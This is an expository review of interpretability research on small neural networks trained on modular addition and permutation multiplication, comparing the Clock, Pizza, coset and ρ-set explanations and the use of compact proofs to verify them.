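McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for a description that covers networks with and without attention. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they propose what they call a simple neuron. Before the ReLU it receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, at the same frequency:

input: cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)
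output weight for c: cos(wc + φ + ψ)

If the phases φ and ψ are equal, the two waves add up to 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), which is the neuron Yip and colleagues described. The new formula also allows the two phases to differ.

McCracken and colleagues fitted the wave model to networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, under many training settings. It fitted the first layer well in all of them. When they replaced the neurons with their fitted waves, the networks still answered every question correctly in a large share of the settings. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. Because the model is fitted to the neurons' inputs, the fits do not depend on the embeddings forming clean circles. Zhong and colleagues had excluded most of their networks for failing this condition.

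Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to their neurons' activations, after the ReLU, whereas McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of waves to the inputs before it. For most neurons both fits can be right, because when a ReLU receives a sum of two waves, its output contains their product.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues use the Chinese remainder theorem to explain how many such neurons together find one answer. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, one can work separately with the remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Both numbers leave 2 when divided by 3, and 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves 1. Divided by 5, they leave 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Of the numbers from 0 to 14, only 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 leave 1 when divided by 3, and only 4, 9 and 14 leave 4 when divided by 5. The only number in both groups is 4, the right answer. Each group is a coset, a set of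 numbers that share a remainder.

A neuron can respond to a coset if its frequency divides the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave at frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and 18. Modulo 67, which is prime, the wave almost repeats. If its value is 1 at 0, it is 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18. It stays positive for 16 steps of six in either direction, so the neuron treats a group of 33 numbers as similar. McCracken and colleagues call this group an approximate coset.

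In this algorithm, neurons at one frequency respond when a and b lie in particular approximate cosets, and they raise the logits of the answers in the matching approximate coset. Neurons at other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer gets strong support at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues prove a bound showing that a few frequencies are enough if they are chosen at random. Four frequencies modulo 59 give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. With a modulus a hundred times larger, eight give the same guarantee. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in their experiments. The growth was similar for prime and composite moduli, but when the modulus was 66 the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

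This describes the networks at a high level. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a graph-search procedure that programmers can write in several ways. They allow that networks may compute these features with "very different pizza or clock circuits". On this account, the two algorithms follow one plan but differ in their details. This claim is modest and well supported. However, any network that adds by combining several circles would fit the plan, so we learn little from the fit about whether the details matter.

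### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further, arguing that the details are also the same and that the Clock, although possible in theory, does not occur in practice.

Their argument starts from the simple neuron. If φ = ψ for every neuron at a given frequency, the input to each neuron can be written as:

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

Only the two brackets depend on a and b, so the inputs affect the whole group of neurons, however many there are, through just two numbers. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two circle points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint and ranges over a disc. If the phases differ, the inputs affect the neurons through four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The pairs (a, b) then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where a and b each set the position around one of two circles.

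Their theorem shows that a group of simple neurons almost surely has one form or the other if the two phases follow the same distribution. Neither form is the Clock, whose circle has the coordinates cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). These coordinates involve products of waves, which cannot be written as the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. The theorem excludes the Clock by assuming simple neurons, so the case against the Clock depends on whether real networks consist of them.

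Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks in four layouts to add modulo 59: ordinary attention, constant attention, no attention with the two embeddings added, and no attention with the embeddings joined end to end. They trained 703 networks with one hidden layer in total according to their main text, or 703 per layout according to an appendix. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activates it most. If a neuron has equal phases for the two inputs, this pair has a = b.

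In the networks that add the embeddings, the neurons lay on the line a = b. In both kinds of transformer they lay close to it, with slightly more spread under ordinary attention. In the networks that join the embeddings, they were scattered widely. The researchers compared the patterns using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two sets of data have the same distribution. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while the networks with joined embeddings differed from the other three kinds by 0.17 to 0.29.

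They also downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they took the neurons that share a frequency and looked for the directions along which their inputs vary most. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc. The neurons of the supposed Clock also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had regarded as a sign of the Pizza algorithm.

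For networks with up to three layers, the researchers used topology, counting loops and cavities in the cloud of activations. A disc has no loop, a circle has one and a torus has two. Over 100 random seeds for each layout and depth, the first layer was mostly a disc in both kinds of transformer and a torus in the networks with joined embeddings. The later layers moved towards a circle. Some logits also looked like discs, but where the researchers checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole in the middle.

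They conclude that networks with all four layouts learn one kind of shape, since a disc is a linear projection of a torus. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a companion abstract by largely the same team, makes the stronger claim that networks converge to "the same algorithmic and geometric solution" across layouts, seeds and training settings.

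### What the 2023 differences still show

For three of the four architectures, the conclusion nearly follows from the design. The torus is the pair of circle points that the embeddings supply. Constant attention adds the embeddings, and the networks without attention either add or concatenate them, so once the embeddings lie on circles, the first ReLU layer can only receive a linear function of the pair. Only ordinary attention can multiply the inputs before the ReLU, so the claim that there is one algorithm depends on the networks that use it.

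The evidence there is mixed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer neurons in these networks also receive a wave in a + b, as the Clock requires. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, too weak to give every neuron this wave. That agrees with the network Nanda and colleagues studied, where attention formed the products at only two of the five frequencies.

The 2023 measures still show a difference between transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied gradient symmetricity to their own networks, the discrepancy between these two kinds of transformer was 0.78, compared with 1.35 between the networks that add embeddings and those that join them. For distance irrelevance, the figures were 0.21 and 1.25. The researchers are right that neither measure sorts every network correctly, but the 0.78 does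 not fit their summary that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics.

The 99 percent figure for the published Clock network is also less decisive than it looks. Most of the variance in the neurons' inputs comes from long midpoints, which occur when the two inputs lie close together on the circle. The Clock and the Pizza make different predictions mainly for short midpoints. The disc supplies almost no signal there, so a small extra wave can determine the logits. Model B's correct logits hardly depended on a − b. If its neurons also receive a disc as input, something outside the disc must make up for the weak signal, either a wave in a + b or a wave at double the frequency. Yip and colleagues found a double-frequency correction in networks with constant attention.

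A more direct test would remove everything outside the disc from a network with ordinary attention and check whether it starts to fail on nearly opposite inputs. The experiments in which McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with simple waves come close to this test, and the networks mostly kept their accuracy. But a network that uses several frequencies can have high accuracy even if each frequency fails on some inputs. Model A's three main circles reached 99.7 percent despite such failures. Comparing the logits on difficult pairs would show more.

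Present evidence suggests that pure Clocks, in which attention completes the multiplication at every frequency, do not occur. The networks that Zhong and colleagues classed as Clocks in 2023 differ measurably from those they classed as Pizzas, but only by degree, and their neurons are less sharply divided than the labels suggest.

### Clock logits without attention

The networks with joined embeddings complicate the picture further. Suppose their neurons' two phases are independent and evenly spread. Adding up the neurons then means integrating over both φ and ψ, and the result is:

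constant × cos w(a + b − c)

The constant is positive, and a − b does not appear. These are exactly the Clock's logits, produced by neurons that receive only a sum of two waves. This would explain the very high distance irrelevance that Zhong and colleagues found in networks that join the embeddings. It may also explain the score of about 0.98 that Sager and colleagues measured in networks of plain ReLU layers.

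The findings of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues for the four layouts are:

| Layout | Inputs to the first ReLU layer | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings added, no attention | Disc | High | Low |
| Constant attention | Disc, phases slightly spread | Closer to the row above than ordinary attention is | Closer to the row above than ordinary attention is |
| Ordinary attention | Disc, phases slightly more spread | Wide range | Wide range |
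| Embeddings joined, no attention | Torus | Low | High |

They think the 2023 measures detect only whether the two phases are equal. This interpretation fits the top and bottom rows well. Zhong and colleagues took high distance irrelevance as a sign of the Clock, but if this interpretation is right, a network can reach it by spreading its phases, without multiplying anything in attention.

### Work from 2026

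Most 2026 research on modular addition concerns why training produces these waves, and much of it fits the phase description. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks in which neurons at different frequencies in effect vote on the answer. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron in a two-layer network settles on one frequency, and that its output phase equals the sum of its two input phases, as in the simple neuron. The input phases are independent and uniform, which is the torus case. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the single frequencies and matching phases to regularities in the training data.

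However, a neuron does not have to settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives a case in which a network with just one neuron ends training with a mixture of frequencies. This network is much smaller than those in the experiments, but the result means that researchers must check in each network whether the neurons have a single frequency.

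The number of circles is also less settled than the logarithmic rule suggests. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained a ReLU network on joined inputs modulo 97 and found that its embeddings and output weights each formed a single circle in one plane. A standard theory of classifiers predicts that the 97 answers will spread over 96 dimensions. Tan and colleagues argue that the penalty on large weights gives the two-dimensional arrangement a lower total loss, although it separates the answers less well. McCracken and colleagues had found that networks rarely rely on one frequency, because a single frequency gives the right answer too small a lead over the others. The strength of the weight penalty may account for the difference.

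The name Clock is still in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 by adding exponents on circles, using four frequencies. It says that attention moves the waves for both inputs to the position where the network reads the answer. This description would fit simple neurons as well as the original Clock, so the name now seems to mean adding angles on a circle in general, whichever part of the network multiplies the waves.

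### When two networks run the same algorithm

Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm depends on which features we compare. The neurons' inputs have nearly the same shape in both kinds of transformer. They have a different shape in networks with joined embeddings, unless a projection of a torus counts as the same shape. The logits of a network with joined embeddings resemble a Clock's, as do those of a Pizza with accompanying circles. The transformers differ in their operations, since one with constant attention never multiplies its inputs before the ReLU, while one with ordinary attention does so a little. All of these networks are the same at the level of the Chinese remainder theorem.

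What to compare should depend on the purpose. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires looking at the operations or the logits, since a pure Pizza fails on opposite inputs and a Clock does not. The shape of the inputs may be more useful for judging whether a finding about one network will carry over to another, because it changes less from one seed to the next.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls comparing one circuit with another "ill-defined", because a circuit can support several interpretations and an interpretation can fit many circuits. It proposes a more formal method, which compares all the circuits that would implement each interpretation. For modular addition, this would mean asking which weight settings count as a Clock, which count as a Pizza, and how much the two groups overlap. *Transformers converge to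 invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) takes a more practical approach. From each of three transformers trained on addition modulo 53, it extracts the small part of the activations that the logits depend on, and it uses ablation to check that this part matters.

Any such comparison also needs a cut-off, and the verdict can depend on it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one step at a time) that track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 always give the right answer. With a threshold of 0.9 for counting a set of hidden units as the circuit, the smallest circuit has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A network's smallest circuit can change size during training while its accuracy stays the same. The cut-off of 0.6 that Zhong and colleagues used on distance irrelevance has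 the same weakness, because the networks with ordinary attention are spread over a wide range and some will fall on either side of any cut-off within that range.

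## Reanalysing the same networks: three accounts of permutation multiplication

Whereas the dispute over Clock and Pizza began with networks that differed in design, three teams studied nearly the same network trained to multiply permutations. It had two embedded inputs and one hidden layer, and they explained it in three ways. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that its neurons detect cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure in the weights that both teams had missed, and used it to prove how accurate some of the networks are.

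### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation of five objects is a rule that sends each of the numbers 1 to 5 to one of these numbers, with no two going to the same place. To multiply two permutations, one applies them in turn, and ab means "first a, then b". Unlike in addition, the order matters. For example, with three objects, if a swaps 1 and 2 and b swaps 2 and 3, then ab sends 1 to 3 (a sends 1 to 2, then b sends 2 to 3), 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. But ba sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

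The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S5, and the 720 permutations of six objects form S6. A group is a set with a multiplication, in which one element (the identity) changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to p − 1 under addition modulo p are also a group, so modular addition is a special case of group multiplication.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, if two permutations both leave 1 in place, so does their product, and the 24 such permutations in S5 form a subgroup. Its cosets sort all 120 permutations into five sets of 24 by where they send 1. Sorting the permutations by which number they send to 5 gives five cosets of another subgroup, the permutations that leave 5 in place. The permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset of both subgroups.

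In addition modulo 15, the remainders of two numbers after division by 3 determine the remainder of their sum. Permutations rarely work like this. If a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 1 to 4, we cannot tell where ab sends 1, because that depends on where b sends 2. The only exception in S5 is whether a permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it can be built from an even or an odd number of swaps. The product of two permutations is even if both are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise.

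A matrix representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. The simplest kind puts a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends i to j, and a 0 everywhere else. For the three-object example:

- a has the rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0), (0 0 1)
- b has the rows (1 0 0), (0 0 1), (0 1 0)
- their matrix product has the rows (0 0 1), (1 0 0), (0 1 0), which is the matrix of ab

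The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For these matrices it counts the objects that stay in place, so it is largest for the identity.

An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. The 5 × 5 permutation matrices for S5 do split, because every permutation leaves a vector with five equal entries unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation. The trace of each matrix is the number of objects its permutation leaves in place, minus one. The one-dimensional sign representation assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations.

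### The network as a matrix multiplier

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network embeds a and b as matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), uses its ReLU neurons to multiply them, and scores each candidate answer c by a trace:

logit of c = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

Here ρ stands for an irreducible representation and c⁻¹ for the inverse of c. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity and the trace reaches its maximum. With the standard representation of S5, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. The trace is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for a wrong one, because two different permutations of five objects agree on at most three objects.

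The formula also covers modular addition, where the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the Clock's score. Chughtai and colleagues therefore regarded the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found as one case of a general method.

They gave four lines of evidence, mostly from one network trained on S5.

1. *Logits.* The logits had a correlation of 0.77 with the trace of the standard representation and 0.51 with the sign, and none with the others. These two patterns explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits, and using them in place of the logits lowered the loss by 70 percent.
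2. *Embeddings.* The embedding matrices could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, which correspond to the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the single entry of the sign.
3. *Hidden neurons.* Of the 128 neurons, 119 carried only the standard representation, seven carried only the sign, and two never fired. From the neurons' activations, the researchers extracted the entries of ρ(ab) with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.
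4. *Ablations.* Removing the part of the activations that carries the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than random guessing, which gives about 4.8. Removing the parts that depend on a alone or on b alone made no difference.

This is strong evidence that the hidden layer contains the matrix of the product and that the network depends on it, but much weaker evidence about how the network computes that matrix. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 products of entries, and these networks have no attention that could compute them. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the ReLU calculation only for the one-dimensional case, where each matrix is a single number. In the neurons that carry the standard representation, the entries of ρ(ab) accounted for 11.3 percent of the variance. The researchers could not explain 12.1 percent of the variance, which they suspected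 was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU.

They also trained transformers and networks without attention on seven groups, and found the same pattern in all of them. However, the representations a network used depended on its random starting weights. Among 50 networks trained on S5, most learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some learned more, and a few relied on others. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but this was only roughly true. The standard representation and its product with the sign both use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned the product much less often.

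### Neurons that detect cosets

Stander and colleagues began with the same patterns and then looked at individual neurons before the ReLU. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. Across all 120 permutations, these numbers took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup.

The simplest case uses the sign, which is +1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. One neuron receives the sign of a minus the sign of b. If the signs match, it receives 0 and outputs 0. If a is even and b is odd, it receives 2 and fires. If a is odd and b is even, it receives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore fires only when the product is odd, but an output of 0 doesn't show that the product is even. A second neuron with the inputs negated fires when a is odd and b is even. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least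 two sign neurons.

Knowing the sign only halves the number of candidates. For the rest, the networks use subgroups such as the permutations that leave 1 in place. Stander and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron for "1 goes to 5", which receives the following numbers:

| Number k | From a, if a sends 1 to k | From b, if b sends k to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
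| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose a sends 1 to 2. If b sends 2 to 5, the neuron receives 2 − 2 = 0. The product ab then sends 1 to 5, so the neuron is correctly silent. If b instead sends 4 to 5, the neuron receives 2 + 2 = 4 and fires, and the product does not send 1 to 5. The two numbers cancel only when a sends 1 to the number that b sends to 5.

But the neuron also outputs 0 when the sum is negative. If a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 1 to 5, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2 and the neuron outputs 0, although the product does not send 1 to 5. As with the sign, a second neuron with reversed signs corrects this. Together the two neurons compute the absolute value of the sum, which is zero if the product sends 1 to 5 and positive otherwise.

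These neurons supply evidence against answers. When a "1 goes to 5" neuron fires, its output weights lower the logits of the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5, relative to the others. S5 has 25 statements of this kind, one for each pair of starting place and destination. Five of them describe the right answer, and all five are true of the product, so the corresponding neurons are silent. Any wrong answer differs from the product in at least two places, so the neurons for those places lower its logit relative to the right answer's.

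Stander and colleagues found the pattern in most neurons across the 128 networks they trained on S5 and the 100 they trained on S6. To measure how well a subgroup accounts for a neuron, they added up the variances of the neuron's input within each coset and divided by the variance over all permutations. The ratio is 0 if the input is constant on every coset. For each neuron, they computed the ratio for every subgroup (156 in S5 and 1,455 in S6) and kept the lowest value. This value was below 1 for over 99.2 percent of neurons. A cut-off of 1 is loose, because with five cosets a neuron passes if its variance within a coset averages less than a fifth of the total, but most neurons had ratios below 10⁻⁶.

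Every network had some neurons for subgroups that leave one object in place, but many also used other kinds, some of them in only one or two neurons. In one S5 network, a neuron responded to the six cosets of a 20-element subgroup, the Frobenius group. The neuron's ratio for that subgroup was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and below 10⁻⁵ after another 30,000.

The researchers then removed neurons to check that the networks depend on the cosets. Removing those with ratios of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two dropped to 99 and 98 percent. When they removed all neurons with ratios above 10⁻⁷, accuracy fell sharply in many networks, although the median network lost 42 neurons and still had 100 percent accuracy. So the neurons that follow cosets are enough to do the task, but some of them are redundant.

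### Why the evidence for matrices had looked so good

Most of what Chughtai and colleagues found is also true of a network that detects cosets. Stander and colleagues show this for the logits. A network that counts how many cosets ab and c share produces logits that correlate with the trace, without multiplying any matrices. For the cosets "i goes to j" in S5, the correlation is perfect, because the number of shared cosets is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, which is one more than the trace of abc⁻¹ in the standard representation.

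The same holds for the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues extracted from the hidden layer. A permutation matrix has a 1 in row 1 and column 5 if the permutation sends 1 to 5, so a neuron that detects whether ab sends 1 to 5 also supplies an entry of the matrix of ab. The output of the neuron in the table varies with a and b individually, but its average over all pairs with the same product is 0 if the product sends 1 to 5 and 2 if it does not. This average is the matrix entry after shifting and rescaling. A researcher who looks for the matrix of ab in such neurons will therefore find it, with almost no error.

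The variances implied by the table are close to those that Chughtai and colleagues measured. If a and b are random, about 39 percent of the variance in the neuron's output depends on a alone, 39 percent on b alone and 12 percent on their product, with 11 percent remaining. For the neurons that carry the standard representation, Chughtai and colleagues measured 39.6, 37.1, 11.3 and 12.1 percent. A neuron that compares two numbers would produce about the same small share that they attributed to a matrix product, and about the same remainder, which they suspected was a by-product.

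The accounts therefore disagree more about how the network computes the hidden layer than about what the layer contains. Matrix multiplication determines whether ab sends 1 to 5 by summing products over all five intermediate places. The neuron instead gives each intermediate place a number and checks whether two numbers are equal.

Stander and colleagues could not replicate the finding that the embeddings work as a lookup table for matrices, except for the sign. They also found evidence which they think the matrix account does not predict. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while the average for neurons for different cosets of related subgroups was −0.002. The output weights thus group neurons by coset, even though neurons for related subgroups often carry the same representation.

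The account by Stander and colleagues also left something unexplained. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations, but each neuron in the trained networks carries only one. They suggested that this may happen because training favours the largest possible lead for the right answer.

### One set of numbers for a whole circuit

Wu and colleagues started from this combination. They trained 100 networks on S5, and every neuron they examined both carried a single representation and followed the cosets of a subgroup. They proved that a function with both properties must have a particular form, which they describe using a "ρ-set", a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only shuffle among themselves. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each permutation's matrix rearranges these vectors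 just as the permutation rearranges the five objects. For S4, the permutations of four objects, one network learned a ρ-set made up of the four corners of a tetrahedron.

If s and t are two vectors from the set, v is a further vector and c is a candidate answer, the neuron for the pair (s, t) has these weights, up to scaling:

- from a: s · ρ(a)v
- from b: −v · ρ(b)t
- to the logit of c: −s · ρ(c)t

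The important finding is that all neurons in a circuit share the same v, and that the circuit has a neuron for every pair (s, t). For the standard representation, the network therefore assigns one number to each of the five objects, and all 25 kinds of neuron use the same five numbers. The neuron for "i goes to j" receives the number of the object that a sends i to, minus the number of the object that b sends to j. The example of Stander and colleagues has this form, with the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

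A circuit for three objects is small enough to work through in full. Let the objects 1, 2 and 3 have the numbers 1, 0 and −1, and let a swap 1 and 2 while b swaps 2 and 3, as before. The nine neurons then output:

| Neuron for | goes to 1 | goes to 2 | goes to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| object 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| object 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| object 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each candidate's penalty is the sum of the outputs for the three statements about where it sends 1, 2 and 3, and the candidate with the lowest penalty wins. The right answer sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, for a penalty of 0. The identity's penalty is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, and the other four candidates have penalties of 1 or 2.

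This example has only one neuron for each statement, without a partner of the opposite sign. Each neuron's ReLU discards negative differences, but for any candidate the differences add up to zero, because every number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So if any difference is not zero, at least one is positive, and the candidate loses support. The coset account needed extra neurons to recover what the ReLU discards, but in a complete circuit the other neurons already do this.

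The example also shows why the trace fits such a network only approximately. Swapping 1 and 3 sends object 1 to the right place, while the identity sends no object to the right place. Counting shared cosets, as the trace does, would give the swap a higher score than the identity, but both get a total of 2.

Wu and colleagues list several gaps in the coset account. Many choices of numbers cancel whenever the product lies in the coset, but not all of them work. If objects 1 and 2 both had the number 4, for example, the neuron could not distinguish them and would stay inactive on some pairs where it should fire. The coset account also specifies little about the output weights, except that they are lower on the coset than off it. It omits the bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit, even though the bias is large in these networks. In the new account, the bias is part of the sign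 circuit, where it cancels an unwanted term.

The ρ-set account also offers an answer to the question about representations of the same size. The smallest set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest set for the standard matrices multiplied by the sign has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100. The six-dimensional representation needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons, far more than the 128 these networks have, and none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned it. The number of neurons a representation needs therefore seems a better measure of its complexity than the size of its matrices.

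Wu and colleagues found the circuit partly by analogy with modular addition. In the modular addition networks that Yip and colleagues had studied, a neuron's input phases determine its output phase. In the permutation networks, a corresponding relation held between a neuron's input and output weights.

### Interventions on a network that cannot use cosets

Besides observing the networks, Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account by changing the networks in ways whose effects the account predicts, such as swapping the two embeddings or reversing the sign of one. The predictions were correct, and the researchers regarded these experiments as the step that made them confident in the account.

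Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the numbers modulo 53 have no subgroups apart from the whole group and zero alone. There are no useful cosets to detect, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. The results were:

| Intervention | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
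| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of the left one | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Each figure is an average over 128 networks. Wu and colleagues trained theirs for fewer steps, so their loss was higher before any intervention, but each intervention's effect was in the same direction in both groups.

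Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues called this a very strange property that the matrix account does not predict, and took it as support for neurons that work as on/off switches. They describe the new loss as about half the original, but their results table shows a fall of more than a millionfold. Wu and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel over the whole circuit, switching to the absolute value is about the same as doubling every activation, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Doubling the logits of a confident network should roughly square its loss, or lower it somewhat further. Squaring an original loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the measured value, and squaring 0.0711 gives 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. Any network whose x/2 parts cancel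 would behave this way, whether or not it detects cosets.

These interventions could have refuted the coset account but did not. They are still poor evidence for it, because they give the same results when it is false. An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that other plausible explanations predict a different result, and Stander and colleagues had compared their explanation with only one alternative.

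### Guarantees from an explanation

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would fail, so they used compact proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced this approach in 2024 with networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and Yip and colleagues had applied it to modular addition.

For S5, the simplest way to find a network's accuracy is to run all 14,400 pairs of permutations through it. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. The alternative is a program, called a verifier, that receives the weights together with an explanation of them. For the ρ-set account, the explanation is a list that assigns each neuron a representation and vectors. The verifier then works as follows:

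1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the idealized network's margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, it computes an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On these pairs the real network must be right, because the difference is too small to change the winner.

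The explanation saves work in step 2. In the three-object circuit, the totals that count against the six candidates are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 for the inputs in the example. Other inputs give the same six totals but assign them to different candidates. The margin is therefore always 1, and checking one pair of inputs is enough to find it. Wu and colleagues prove that the same holds for every network that follows the ρ-set formula. With this shortcut, the verifier's running time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time needed to test every input grows with its cube.

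A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. If the list is wrong, the idealized network will be unlike the real one, the limit in step 3 will be large, and the guaranteed accuracy will be low. The verifier uses only the size of the part of the network that the explanation leaves out, so it has to assume that this part always favours the strongest wrong answer. The size of this part therefore measures how messy the network is relative to the explanation, and the margin determines how large it can be before the guaranteed accuracy falls.

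For the 100 networks trained on S5, the average results were:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | not given separately |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. It was at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks.

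Wu and colleagues inspected the weights of the networks with poor guarantees and found two ways in which they depart from the account. In some, the vector v is not the same for all neurons in a circuit. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably got stuck in a worse solution. In others, the circuit lacks neurons for some pairs of vectors, and the researchers speculate that these networks approximate the sum over pairs by something like the numerical integration found in modular addition. They counted a network with either departure among the 45 that do not fit. They looked for these departures because the guarantees had failed, so the 91.7 percent is a figure for networks sorted after the fact. But anyone can check the weights for both departures without running the verifier.

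The share of networks that fit also depends on the group. Of 100 networks trained on S4, 48 did not fit, compared with 78 for A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the number of incomplete circuits for A5 by using wider hidden layers and less weight decay, but this had little effect.

The time saved is modest, about a factor of three, and excludes the work of finding the explanation. The program that assigns vectors to neurons is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the result that gave the best guarantee. Choosing the best result is legitimate because no explanation can push the guarantee above the true accuracy, but with this extra work, explaining a network took longer than testing it. For a group this small, the value of the proof is in what we learn from it about the explanation.

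### What a guarantee of zero leaves open

A lower bound of zero on accuracy does not show that an explanation is false. The coset verifier gave zero for every network, even those that Wu and colleagues understand well, whose neurons do detect cosets. The coset account is incomplete, and the verifier had to assume the worst case for whatever the account leaves open. The coset account's idealized networks had a positive margin, but the bound on their difference from the real networks was much larger than that margin.

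The result also depends on the worst-case assumptions Wu and colleagues made when they translated an informal description into a program, and they acknowledge that some may have been harsher than necessary. To make the test fairer, they trained networks without a bias, which the coset account does not cover, but the guarantee was still zero. A cleverer verifier might do better, though it would probably have to include some of the structure that the ρ-set account added.

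The ρ-set account had a similar failure. When Wu and colleagues tried to guarantee a limit on the loss instead of the accuracy, neither of their two methods gave a meaningful one, even though the accuracy guarantees for many of the same networks were close to 100 percent. The explanation was the same in both cases, so the failure came from the method of calculation. A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but after a low one researchers must examine the weights to find out whether the explanation or the proof needs work.

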